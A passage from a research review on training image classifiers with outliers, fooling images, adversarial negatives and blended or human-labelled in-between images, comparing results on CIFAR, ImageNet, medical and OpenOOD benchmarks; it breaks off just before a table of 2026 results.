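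The content of the outlier seems to matter less than one might expect, since OpenMix brought a clear improvement even when Gaussian noise replaced the outlier photographs, though real photographs did better. Blending a horse with noise produces a noisy horse, so the network learned to lower its confidence when the evidence for a class was weak. This may also be why OpenMix helped on degraded images. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised the average AUROC for detecting mistakes from 73.3% to 80.4%.

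Zhu and colleagues add a theorem that blending increases the number of training examples in sparsely populated regions of feature space. They model the blends as two normal distributions, one on either side of a known class, so the result follows almost directly from that assumption. The theorem doesn't cover what the network learns in those regions.

OpenMix also loses much of outlier exposure's advantage on unknown images, and Zhu and colleagues don't report its ECE. They don't try their target on a blend of two known classes, which could be labeled, for example, 0.3 "fish", 0.3 "hen" and 0.4 "reject". This label would indicate that a fish-hen resembles both animals but belongs to neither class, and making such blends would require no outside photographs.

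## Tests against attacks, fooling images and corruptions

Most of the test images described so far were not designed to defeat a particular classifier. An attacker can study a trained classifier and make an image to fool it, which is a much harder test of whether classifiers become more robust, as the 2020 proposal suggested they might. Ordinary damage such as noise or blur is a separate test, and training on negatives can make a classifier better at resisting attacks but worse at handling damaged images.

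### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for fooling images, meaningless pictures that a network labels confidently. Their evolutionary search keeps the best image found so far for each class, alters one of them at random, and uses the altered image to replace the best image of any class for which it scores higher. In their most successful version, a small pattern-generating network turns each pixel's position into a colour, which favours stripes, symmetry and repetition. Against a network trained on ImageNet, the search reached a median confidence of 88.1%, compared with 86.7% for photographs the network classified correctly.

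The obvious remedy is to train on these images as negatives. Nguyen and colleagues put them in an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and reran the search against the new network. On MNIST they did this fourteen times, adding each round's fooling images to the extra class. The table shows some of the rounds.

| MNIST network | Fooling images in its training set | Median confidence on newly evolved images (%) |
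|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0 | 99.99 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52 |
| 5 | 9,000 | 97.55 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96 |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15 |

The median dropped well below 97% only twice, and both times it recovered in the next round. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1% throughout, so measuring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

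Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after a single round. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because a network can tell their patterns from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits. But retraining required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class had, and it did not prevent fooling without that imbalance.

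Nguyen and colleagues also gave the retrained network 70 images from a website where people breed the same kind of pattern into recognisable pictures. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had evidently learned the generator's style, which helps only against attackers who use that generator, as the second search did. They had also fooled the original network by gradient ascent, and trying that on the retrained network would have been a more demanding test.

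A reject class can be just as narrow when it contains real photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The MNIST result suggests a possible weakness in the 2020 proposal, because the fusion procedure also raises a classifier's scores for chosen classes. A classifier that has learned to reject one batch of fish-hens may still be confident about a new batch made by running the procedure on the retrained classifier.

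### Searching for the worst noise

Hein and colleagues moved the search into training. They first tried a plain version, in which half of every batch is noise and the loss penalises the largest class probability on it. In the stronger version, each noise image Z first goes through a search for the nearby image u that the current network labels most confidently:

maximise over u: max_k log p_k(u), with no pixel of u more than 0.3 from Z

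Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this is a large neighbourhood. The network then learns to lower its confidence on u. The search takes 40 steps and restarts in every batch, so the negatives reflect the network's current weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues had to finish training a whole network before they could search for its new weaknesses.

The table gives average confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks, where 0.1 is the minimum.

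| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise as negatives | Worst nearby noise as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Plain noise training looks perfect in the first row and nearly useless in the second. The stronger version remained robust even though the search at test time took 200 steps, five times as many as in training. It also didn't reduce accuracy, with an error rate of 8.44% compared with 8.87% for the ordinary network.

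Its protection has clear limits, though. The test used the same kind of noise as training, altered within the same distance. In Hein and colleagues' test with clipped, scaled-up noise, the share of images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for house numbers. CIFAR-100 photographs were unaffected, as one would expect if a network learns little about unfamiliar animals from noise. Average confidence fell on the altered CIFAR-10 photographs, but AUROC was 0.51, no better than guessing. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.03 because it was more confident in the altered photographs than in the real ones.

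### A target that fades with distance

The standard defence against altered photographs is adversarial training. For each training photograph, it searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the altered photograph its original label. This requires the network to be confident everywhere within the permitted distance of a training photograph, but doesn't specify how it should behave farther away.

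Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed label with one that fades. If the largest change to any pixel is d and the permitted maximum is ε, the target is

m × (correct label) + (1 − m) × (uniform distribution), where m = (1 − d/ε)^10

With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 1 for the original photograph, 0.41 at a tenth of the permitted distance ε, and 0.10, almost exactly uniform, at half of it. Half of each batch is unaltered photographs with their ordinary labels. The network is meant to continue the uniform output beyond ε, so that a confidence threshold can reject altered images of many kinds.

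A small example from Stutz and colleagues shows why this can also be easier to learn. Suppose there are only two images, one of each class, so close together that an attacker can turn either into the other. The first makes up 70% of the data. Adversarial training then trains the network towards both labels at both images, so it predicts the more common label for both and misclassifies the rarer image. With a uniform target for attacked images, the best output gives the right class a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 at the first image and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 at the second, so the network classifies both correctly, though not very confidently.

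### Attacking the threshold

A test of a defence that can reject images is meaningful only if the attack is designed to push a wrong class's probability above the rejection threshold. Many attacks are designed only to lower the probability of the correct class. Against a ten-class network, such an attack might end with 5% for the correct class and between 10% and 11% for each of the others. The prediction is wrong, but any sensible threshold will reject it, so the defence appears to have succeeded without being tested against confident errors.

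Stutz and colleagues attacked their own method by maximising the confidence of the wrong classes. They used seven attacks with many random restarts and counted the worst result for each photograph. On house numbers, the attacks together succeeded on 39.1% of images, while the best single run succeeded on 23.6% and the second best on 13.7%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, one run succeeded on 52.1% of images and all the attacks together on 56.0%. A quick evaluation would therefore have overstated the robustness of the new method much more than that of the old one.

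The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Every network could reject images, using a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the unaltered photographs it classifies correctly. In every row except the last, the figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fading target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel, as in training | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
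| The same, twice as large | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on the overall size of the change | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| At most ten pixels changed | 84.7 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 83.3 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Error on unaltered photographs, nothing rejected | 8.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 |

The fading target helped most against types of attack that were absent from training, and it reduced accuracy far less than adversarial training did. It was slightly worse against the type used in training, where attacks still succeeded on more than two thirds of the photographs. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against stability, did considerably better against that type, at 43.5%, but it used a network roughly ten times larger.

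The zero for altered noise is striking because the network never trained on noise, but the search was much narrower than the one Nguyen and colleagues ran. It started from random pixels and could change each by only 0.03.

Stutz and colleagues also averaged a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 7 in varying proportions and plotted two networks' confidence on the blends. The network trained with the fading target quickly dropped to a nearly uniform output between the two digits, even though its training set contained no blends. The network trained with ordinary adversarial training stayed confident throughout. The test covered only one pair of digits, and they did not try to raise the networks' confidence on the blends.

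### Outliers as a way to remove bad features

Training on outliers can also help a classifier label attacked images correctly instead of rejecting them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), who are not the group behind the boundary-seeking GAN, add outliers with uniform targets to both ordinary and adversarial training in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*. In adversarial training, the attack also alters the outliers.

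Lee and colleagues divide a network's features into two kinds. Robust features, such as the shape of a hen's comb, go reliably with one class. Non-robust features, such as a faint texture, are weakly informative and easy for an attacker to change. They assume that photographs of unrelated things share the textures but lack the comb. If a network uses the textures to classify a photograph of a house number as a hen, training with a uniform target, which gives every class equal probability, penalises it for using the textures but not for using the comb.

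They work this out for a two-class linear classifier. Let η be the strength of the link between the non-robust features and the class they suggest, and a the distance by which the attack shifts a feature. If the classifier already uses the robust feature, one outlier changes the weights in proportion to these average gradients:

robust feature: a/2; non-robust features: (η + a)/2

Both kinds of weight shrink, but the non-robust ones shrink faster. With η = 1 and a = 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for the robust weight and 0.75 for the non-robust one. Training on the labelled photographs has to restore the influence that the robust feature loses.

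The assumption that outliers lack the robust features is reasonable for house numbers but not for a fish-hen, which has recognisable fins and a comb. Training a classifier with many classes towards a uniform target on a fish-hen penalises it for using the features that identify fish and hens. So this argument favours unrelated outliers over in-between images.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

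| Known classes and training method | No outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.9 | 27.8 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 48.3 | 53.8 |

The gains are mostly small, and they look larger than they are under weaker attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose 6.9 points (from 49.9% to 56.8%) under a common gradient attack but only 1.7 points under AutoAttack. Giving the outliers five times as much weight raised accuracy further against the first type of attack but lowered it against a stronger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that outliers contain few of the features that stronger attacks exploit.

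Outlier images of house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and fashion products all improved CIFAR-10 accuracy under the gradient attack by about three points, so the subject of the images made little difference. The similar gains fit the idea that unrelated images share the same unhelpful textures.

These figures all come from networks with adversarial training. For ordinary training with outliers, Lee and colleagues report only accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't show that uniform targets alone protect against attack. Hein and colleagues' results suggest that such targets alone don't, since plain noise training left the CIFAR-10 network fully confident on altered photographs.

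The results for combining outliers with mixup also come from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 5.5% for the ordinary network, 4.8% with outliers, 4.1% with mixup and 3.9% with both. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 25.1%, 24.4%, 22.6% and 21.6%. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error on both datasets, but mixup alone reduced error more than outliers alone.

### The cost on degraded photographs

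*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%. This is evidence against the idea that uniform targets mainly remove unhelpful textures, since removing them should help a classifier cope with noisy photographs.

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024; not the group behind OpenOOD) found the same problem with several outlier methods. They added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs and measured how many the networks still classified correctly. The outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs. DUL is the team's own method. All figures are percentages.

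| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| Uniform targets | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| Energy loss | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 |
| POEM | 94.3 | 78.9 | 3.3 |
| DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |

Uniform targets lowered accuracy on noisy photographs by almost 15 points, with practically no loss on clean ones. Many of the papers on synthetic negatives report only clean accuracy, which would not reveal this loss. Its size depends on the outliers. With photographs from a different collection, it was about seven points. On ImageNet-200, accuracy under noise hardly changed, but the benefit was also small, with FPR95 improving by less than five points.

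Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the conflict. It puts a lower limit on the loss for shifted images of known classes, and this limit rises as the outputs on unknown images approach the uniform distribution. The limit is trivial unless shifted and unknown images are hard for the network to tell apart.

However, the loss in the theorem is cross-entropy, which can rise without any more mistakes. If a ten-class network lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.2 and splits the rest equally among the other classes, its loss grows from 0.11 to 1.61, but its prediction is still right. So the theorem explains why confidence should fall on noisy photographs better than why accuracy does. Accuracy probably falls because a nearly uniform output leaves the class probabilities so close that a little noise can change their order.

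A much lower weight on the outliers avoids part of the damage. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the uniform-target loss. Without this loss, the error rate on noisy photographs was 9.6% and FPR95 was 35.2%. With a weight of 0.5, the error rate rose to 18.5% and FPR95 fell to 5.6%. With a weight of 0.0005, they were 13.6% and 8.4%, so this weight gave about nine tenths of the improvement in detection with less than half of the increase in error.

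DUL, short for decoupled uncertainty learning, tries to avoid this drawback altogether. The network's outputs set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities instead of a single set. The parameters (8, 2) and (4, 1) both average to 80% hen and 20% fish, but the second pair gives a wider range around that average. DUL fine-tunes a trained network to widen the range on outliers, while a penalty keeps the average close to its original value. The width of the range serves as the OOD score, and the class probabilities stay usable.

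On CIFAR-10 this preserved accuracy under noise and detected outliers slightly better than uniform targets did. Adding DUL's penalty to the energy loss also worked, giving 87.5% accuracy under noise and an FPR95 of 6.2%. Adding it to uniform targets restored the accuracy but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, which makes sense because one part of the loss rewards a uniform output while the other penalizes it. These results suggest that the conflict comes largely from the choice of target, not from training on outliers itself.

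DUL would still confidently label an image that blends a fish and a hen as "hen", but it would also give the image a separate score marking it as unfamiliar. A classifier could use that score to reject the image, but this would not meet the 2020 paper's goal of better confidence predictions unless the developer reports both the confidence and the score.

### Synthetic images that keep their class

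Training on synthetic images has worked much better against corruptions when the images have ordinary class labels. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached an average accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with many kinds of corruption. They reached 74.9% on the CIFAR-100 equivalent.

One method mixes a million images from a diffusion model with real photographs in every batch. It also repaints some of the images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces the textures but keeps the shapes. A synthetic hen with the brushwork of an oil painting is still labelled "hen", so the network has to rely on the outline. Repainting made the synthetic images much less similar to real photographs by the usual measure, but more useful for training. On CIFAR-100, the best results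 came from repainting 40% to 50% of the synthetic images.

As with GeNIe's pictures, the label matters at least as much as the picture. Labelling the same oddly textured hen "none of the above" would teach the network to reject hens with unusual textures.

Labelled synthetic images also help against attacks. Siedel and colleagues note that all the top entries for adversarial robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, use generated data.

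Generated images are a poor substitute for real ones. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained on real ImageNet photographs with networks trained only on generated images. A mild attack reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on photographs from 76.8% to 20.5%, about a quarter of its original accuracy. The same architecture trained on 16 million generated images fell from 51.0% to 5.1%, a tenth of its original accuracy. Networks trained only on generated images were also more vulnerable to common corruptions, and a mixture of real and generated images worked best.

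### Fused images under attack

None of the work discussed here tests fused-class negatives under attack. The closest result is for mixed labels. Lee and colleagues combined adversarial training with CutMix, whose patchwork images contain two known classes, and CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 49.1%. Unrelated outliers with uniform targets raised it to 50.0%. They attribute the difference to texture, because CutMix rearranges patches of the training photographs and so adds hardly any new local detail. Images fused from the same known classes might have the same weakness, although gradient ascent on a classifier can also produce patterns that no training photograph contains.

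A proper test would extend the work of Nguyen and colleagues by training a classifier on fish-hens and then running the fusion procedure against it. It would also need altered photographs, an attack that aims for high confidence, and a check on noisy images of real fish and hens. If fresh fish-hens still fooled the classifier, the next step would be to make new ones throughout training, as Hein and colleagues do with noise. That could take a lot of computation. The search Hein and colleagues use takes 40 steps on small images, but Addepalli and colleagues needed several hundred steps to develop one clean object at ImageNet size.

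## Human judgements of in-between images

The right training target for an in-between image depends on what the image shows, and asking people what they see is the obvious way to find out.

### Disagreement about ordinary photographs

The largest study used ordinary photographs. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each person sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, and each image received about 51 answers. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image a soft label, which is the share of answers each class received. If 30 out of 50 people click "cat" and 20 click "dog", the label is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog.

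Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of these images at a time, once with the soft labels and once with the usual single labels. The soft labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5% to 84.5%, and on a more distant set of ImageNet photographs from 49.4% to 51.4%. They also made the networks much less confident in their mistakes but only slightly less confident in their correct answers. The ImageNet set labels a zebra as a horse and an ibex as a deer, whereas a test of OOD detection might treat both as unknown animals. The accuracy gain on that set therefore means that the networks extended their known classes more sensibly, not that they rejected unknown inputs.

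A second experiment compared the human labels with cheaper ones. Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them with single labels, mixup, human answers or class averages. With class averages, every cat photograph gets the same label, which is the average of people's answers to all the cats. The table shows the cross-entropy of a VGG network, where lower is better.

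| Labels for fine-tuning | Against people's answers | Against standard labels | New photographs, standard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Class averages of human answers | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Human answers for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Labels for each image were clearly the best predictor of people's answers. On new photographs, though, class averages did almost as well, so most of that gain came from learning which classes people confuse. The averages did slightly better than the individual labels with a PyramidNet (0.32 against 0.34), and mixup did better than the individual labels with one of the ResNets (0.43 against 0.48).

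The evidence for robustness to attack is weak. Under a one-step attack, human labels raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, lowered it slightly for two and made no difference to one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. An attack that repeated the step many times reduced accuracy to 0% with single labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly with human labels. Peterson and colleagues take this to mean that the networks are harder to attack, but a lower loss may only mean less confidence in the same wrong answers.

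Real photographs also contain few in-between cases. Peterson and colleagues found most of the disagreement in about 30% of the images, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of the images overall an uncertainty score below 0.1. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the 32-pixel resolution, which Peterson and colleagues chose partly because it makes answers vary, rather than from objects that combine two classes. Participants also had to pick one of the ten class names, even if they thought none of them fit.

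### What people see in a blend

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, asked 159 people about mixup blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first task, 70 participants looked at a series of blends of the same two photographs and chose the one they thought other people would see as half and half. Their average choice was close to the true midpoint. For 101 of the 249 pairs, the chosen midpoint was off by 0.15 or more in at least one version of the task, but only nine pairs showed such a shift in every version, so much of the variation may be noise or differences between participants.

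In the second task, 81 people estimated the proportions of 2,070 blends and rated their confidence. The median estimate followed a roughly S-shaped curve. It was about right at the midpoint but changed faster there than a straight line would, which fits older findings that people tend to see one category or the other.

Judgements of individual blends differed much more from the blending proportions. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and an equal blend of a car and a bird to be 87% car. They judged a blend of 25% dog and 75% airplane to be 42% dog. The share of the pixels evidently doesn't determine what stands out. Average confidence fell from 0.79 for 90:10 blends to 0.63 for equal ones.

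These participants knew which two classes each blend contained, so they could only divide their answer between those two. Another eight people could spread their answer over all ten classes, and they sometimes gave part of it to a class that was not in the blend. Eight people are too few to show how often this happens, but their answers suggest that the second task may not show what people would see unprompted.

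Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary photographs and the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. In one version they softened the human labels further where people had been unsure. All figures are averages over both networks, and lower is better.

| Labels on the blends | Loss against people's answers | Attack score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
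| No blends | 2.02 | 13.1 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 | 12.8 | 0.24 |
| Uniform | 2.16 | 12.7 | 0.25 |
| Mixup proportions | 1.65 | 10.6 | 0.23 |
| Human proportions | 1.78 | 11.7 | 0.24 |
| Human proportions and confidence | 1.48 | 8.9 | 0.19 |

This experiment is a rare direct test of a uniform target on images between two known classes, and the uniform target did no better than random labels. Compared with leaving the blends out, it slightly improved calibration but not the match with people's answers. The test images were all ordinary photographs of known classes, so the experiment doesn't measure whether uniform targets lower confidence on unknown images, which is their main purpose.

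Proportions judged by people did no better than mixup's own, and the small difference was within the variation between runs. Adding people's confidence helped on all three measures, most clearly on calibration, but it also made the labels softer. The main comparison didn't include mixup labels softened by a fixed amount, so the benefit may come from the extra softness rather than from knowing which blends confused people.

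Mixup normally makes new blends for each batch, so people can't label them all by hand. Collins and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the human estimates for each pair of classes and used it to correct mixup's labels throughout training. The loss was 1.16 with the correction and 1.15 without it, and the calibration error was 0.10 either way. They report a gain in robustness, but the attack score changed only from 7.5 to 7.3, with a margin of error of more than 2. Plain mixup with fresh blends also did much better than training on the 2,070 hand-labelled ones, so at this scale adding blends helped more than improving their labels.

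### Digits that could be either of two

A pixel blend of two images often looks like two things at once rather than one thing that could be either. Two groups have tried to generate images of a single ambiguous thing, but neither asked a panel of people to label the results.

Mukhoti and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST for *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They averaged the codes of two digits in an autoencoder, decoded the result and took its labels from the softmax outputs of several networks. They discarded images on which the networks disagreed strongly, treating those as junk. Weiss and colleagues object that this is circular, because the images were selected with the same kind of uncertainty score that the dataset is meant to test. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images have unambiguous labels.

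Weiss and colleagues' own generator trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so that no third digit can appear between a 0 and a 7. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters of codes, and the generator makes images from the gap between them. A part of the network that has learned to tell the clusters apart labels the images. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each dataset themselves and judged few of the digits to be bad. One of the bad ones was meant to lie between 0 and 1, but most people would call it a 0. They leave a proper study with human participants to future work.

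An ordinary classifier often misses this kind of ambiguity. It ranked the two intended classes first and second for only 32% of the ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous clothes. When the training data included other ambiguous images from the same generator, these figures rose to 95% and 87%, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Training on in-between images can therefore teach a network to split its prediction between the two correct classes, at least for images from the generator used in training.

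Mukhoti and colleagues use two scores to separate ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. They first measure the density of training images around the new image in the network's feature space. If the density is low, they treat the image as unknown and ignore the class probabilities. If it is high, they use softmax entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are spread across classes, to identify ambiguous images. In a test of separating images of clothes from ordinary and ambiguous digits, where only the digits were known data, softmax entropy alone reached an AUROC of about 84%, while density reached 99.9%. The density result depended on a network built to keep different inputs apart in its feature space. In two older designs, density scored only about 71% and 89%.

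Confusing the two wastes money when a developer has to decide which images to pay people to label. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ways of selecting images from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Selecting by density brought a network to 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while selecting by softmax entropy never got accuracy above 50%, because it kept picking ambiguous digits whose class no label could settle.

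Methods do not always separate ambiguity from novelty this cleanly. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared several and found that their estimates of the two influence each other, although in theory only novelty should depend on the model. If a density score is fitted to a training set with many in-between images, such as fish-hens, new fish-hens will score as familiar, so a developer who wants to reject them should leave them out when fitting the density.

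### When experts disagree

Medicine has real in-between images, and expert opinions on them are expensive. In *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) studied 3,152 images of bowel polyps, each classified by seven pathologists as one of two types. They tested eight large pretrained networks, adding a simple final layer to each. Average ECE was 0.035 over all test images but 0.191 on those where the pathologists split four to three.

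An earlier remedy softens each label according to how many pathologists agreed. SCALE imitates this without the votes:

1. It takes the ten training images of each type that the final layer classifies most confidently.
2. It averages the features of opposite pairs in six different proportions.
3. It turns each proportion into an imaginary vote of seven pathologists, and the vote into a soft label.
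4. It retrains the final layer on the real images and the averaged features together.

The table gives ECE on the images with split votes, averaged over the eight networks.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.191 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.175 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.151 |
| SCALE | 0.135 |
| Labels from real votes | 0.123 |

SCALE recovered 77% to 83% of the improvement from real votes, depending on the formula that turns votes into labels, and lost no accuracy. But ordinary label smoothing, which treats every image alike, gives about 59% of the best improvement in the table, so imitating disagreement accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement.

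The test is also noisy, because only 164 images had split votes. With about 11 images in each of 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an ECE of around 0.1 by chance. Liu and Hassanpour repeated the training ten times, but this doesn't reduce the noise from having so few test images. The consistent gains on two larger tissue datasets, where average ECE fell by about a fifth, are better evidence that the method improves calibration, though those datasets have no votes to compare it with.

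SCALE resembles the 2020 proposal in making its in-between examples from a trained classifier's most confident cases. But it doesn't produce images, and every polyp in the dataset belongs to one of the two types, so "neither" is not a possible answer.

### From answers to targets

If half of the people asked call a digit a 4 and half call it a 9, a uniform output over ten classes has an average loss of 2.30 against their answers, compared with 0.69 for an even split between 4 and 9. If four out of five people say that an image between a fish and a hen is neither animal, a label split between fish and hen gives no probability to the most common answer. A target with a reject class could match the answers in both cases if its reject probability were the share of people who say "neither".

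The existing data can't supply that share. If people had to label a fish-hen image as either "fish" or "hen", they might well split evenly while all agreeing that it is neither, and the result would look just like true ambiguity. Some might want to answer "both", which probabilities that sum to one can't express either.

None of these studies used fused class impressions, so their results may not apply to them. A mixup blend has a known proportion to compare with people's estimates, whereas a fused image has only a number of optimisation steps for each class. An image for which VGG-F assigns equal probability to two classes might look to a person like a slightly unusual fish, or like nothing recognisable.

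Peterson and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for 200 judgements. At that rate, collecting 51 judgements for each of a thousand fused images would cost about $380 in participant pay. The answer options would need to include "neither" and "both", and participants should not know beforehand which classes went into each image.

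## Independent benchmarks and field data

Most of the detection results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, with test images and settings they chose themselves. A fixed protocol limits these choices. Tests on medical scans, diseased leaves and street scenes also show whether the gains extend beyond the usual image sets of everyday objects.

### One protocol for forty methods

OpenOOD v1.5 supports about 40 methods and fixes the images that each may use for training, tuning and testing.

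| Known classes | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Permitted training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, house numbers, textures, places | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | As for CIFAR-10 | As for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K (all 1,000 classes) | As for ImageNet-200 | As for ImageNet-200 | None |

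SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. The training outliers share no category with the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, their categories overlapped, which Zhang and colleagues say silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Adjustable settings must be tuned on a separate set of unknown images, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned their boundary-seeking GAN on images from the test sets.

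The benchmark also leaves out the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN because their visible artefacts make them too easy to detect. Several of the small-image experiments, including Wahd's, used such sets, so some of their gains may come from detecting the artefacts.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The methods in the second, third and fourth rows rescore a trained classifier without further training. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and ASH discards most of the activations in a late layer before scoring.

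| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| VOS (outliers sampled as features) | 87.7 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| OE with real outliers | 94.8 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

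Training with real outliers clearly beat rescoring on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, it was only 1.5 points better than plain confidence on near-OOD images and slightly worse on far-OOD ones. ASH, which needs no retraining, gained almost four points on those far-OOD images but did badly on CIFAR-10. No method came first in every test.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test images resemble them. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, which they attribute to the similarity between the 597 outlier classes and TinyImageNet. The classes don't overlap, but both sets consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the effects of shrinking.

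VOS is the main test of synthetic negatives in this comparison, and its results are nearly the same as those of the energy score on an ordinary classifier. NPOS, which also samples outliers as features, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 94.5% on ImageNet-200, the highest of any method tested without special data augmentation. On near-OOD images it reached only 79.4%, about four points below plain confidence. NPOS also changes the rest of the training, so neither result is due to the outliers alone. Still, Dream-OOD showed the same split between far and near on ImageNet-200.

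In-between images with mixed labels did surprisingly well. With ImageNet-200 as the known data, RegMixup, which adds blends of known classes to ordinary training, reached an AUROC of 84.1% on near-OOD images and 90.8% on far-OOD images. It came within a point of OE on near-OOD images and beat it by almost two points on far-OOD images, even though it used no outside photographs. RegMixup also raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%, while OE lowered it to 85.8%. But the detection gain depended on the scoring method. With ASH instead of plain confidence, RegMixup lowered near-OOD AUROC by three points.

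The benchmark has no outlier-training results for the full ImageNet, which is the setting of the fish-hen. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets, and knew of no such method that had succeeded at that scale. The best near-OOD result there was 82.2%, from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on distorted photographs that keep their class labels. ASH alone reached 78.2%.

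Those figures also come from clean test photographs. A harder version of the test adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same thousand classes to the known images, and a detector should accept these too. On this version, near-OOD AUROC for plain confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and RegMixup scored only slightly higher, at 61.3%.

### The same protocol in 2026

Wan and colleagues followed this protocol when they tested their softened targets (AOE), and they included newer methods among their baselines. The table gives FPR95 in percent. T2FNorm normalises a network's features during training and uses no outliers, while OCL assigns outliers to a reject class.

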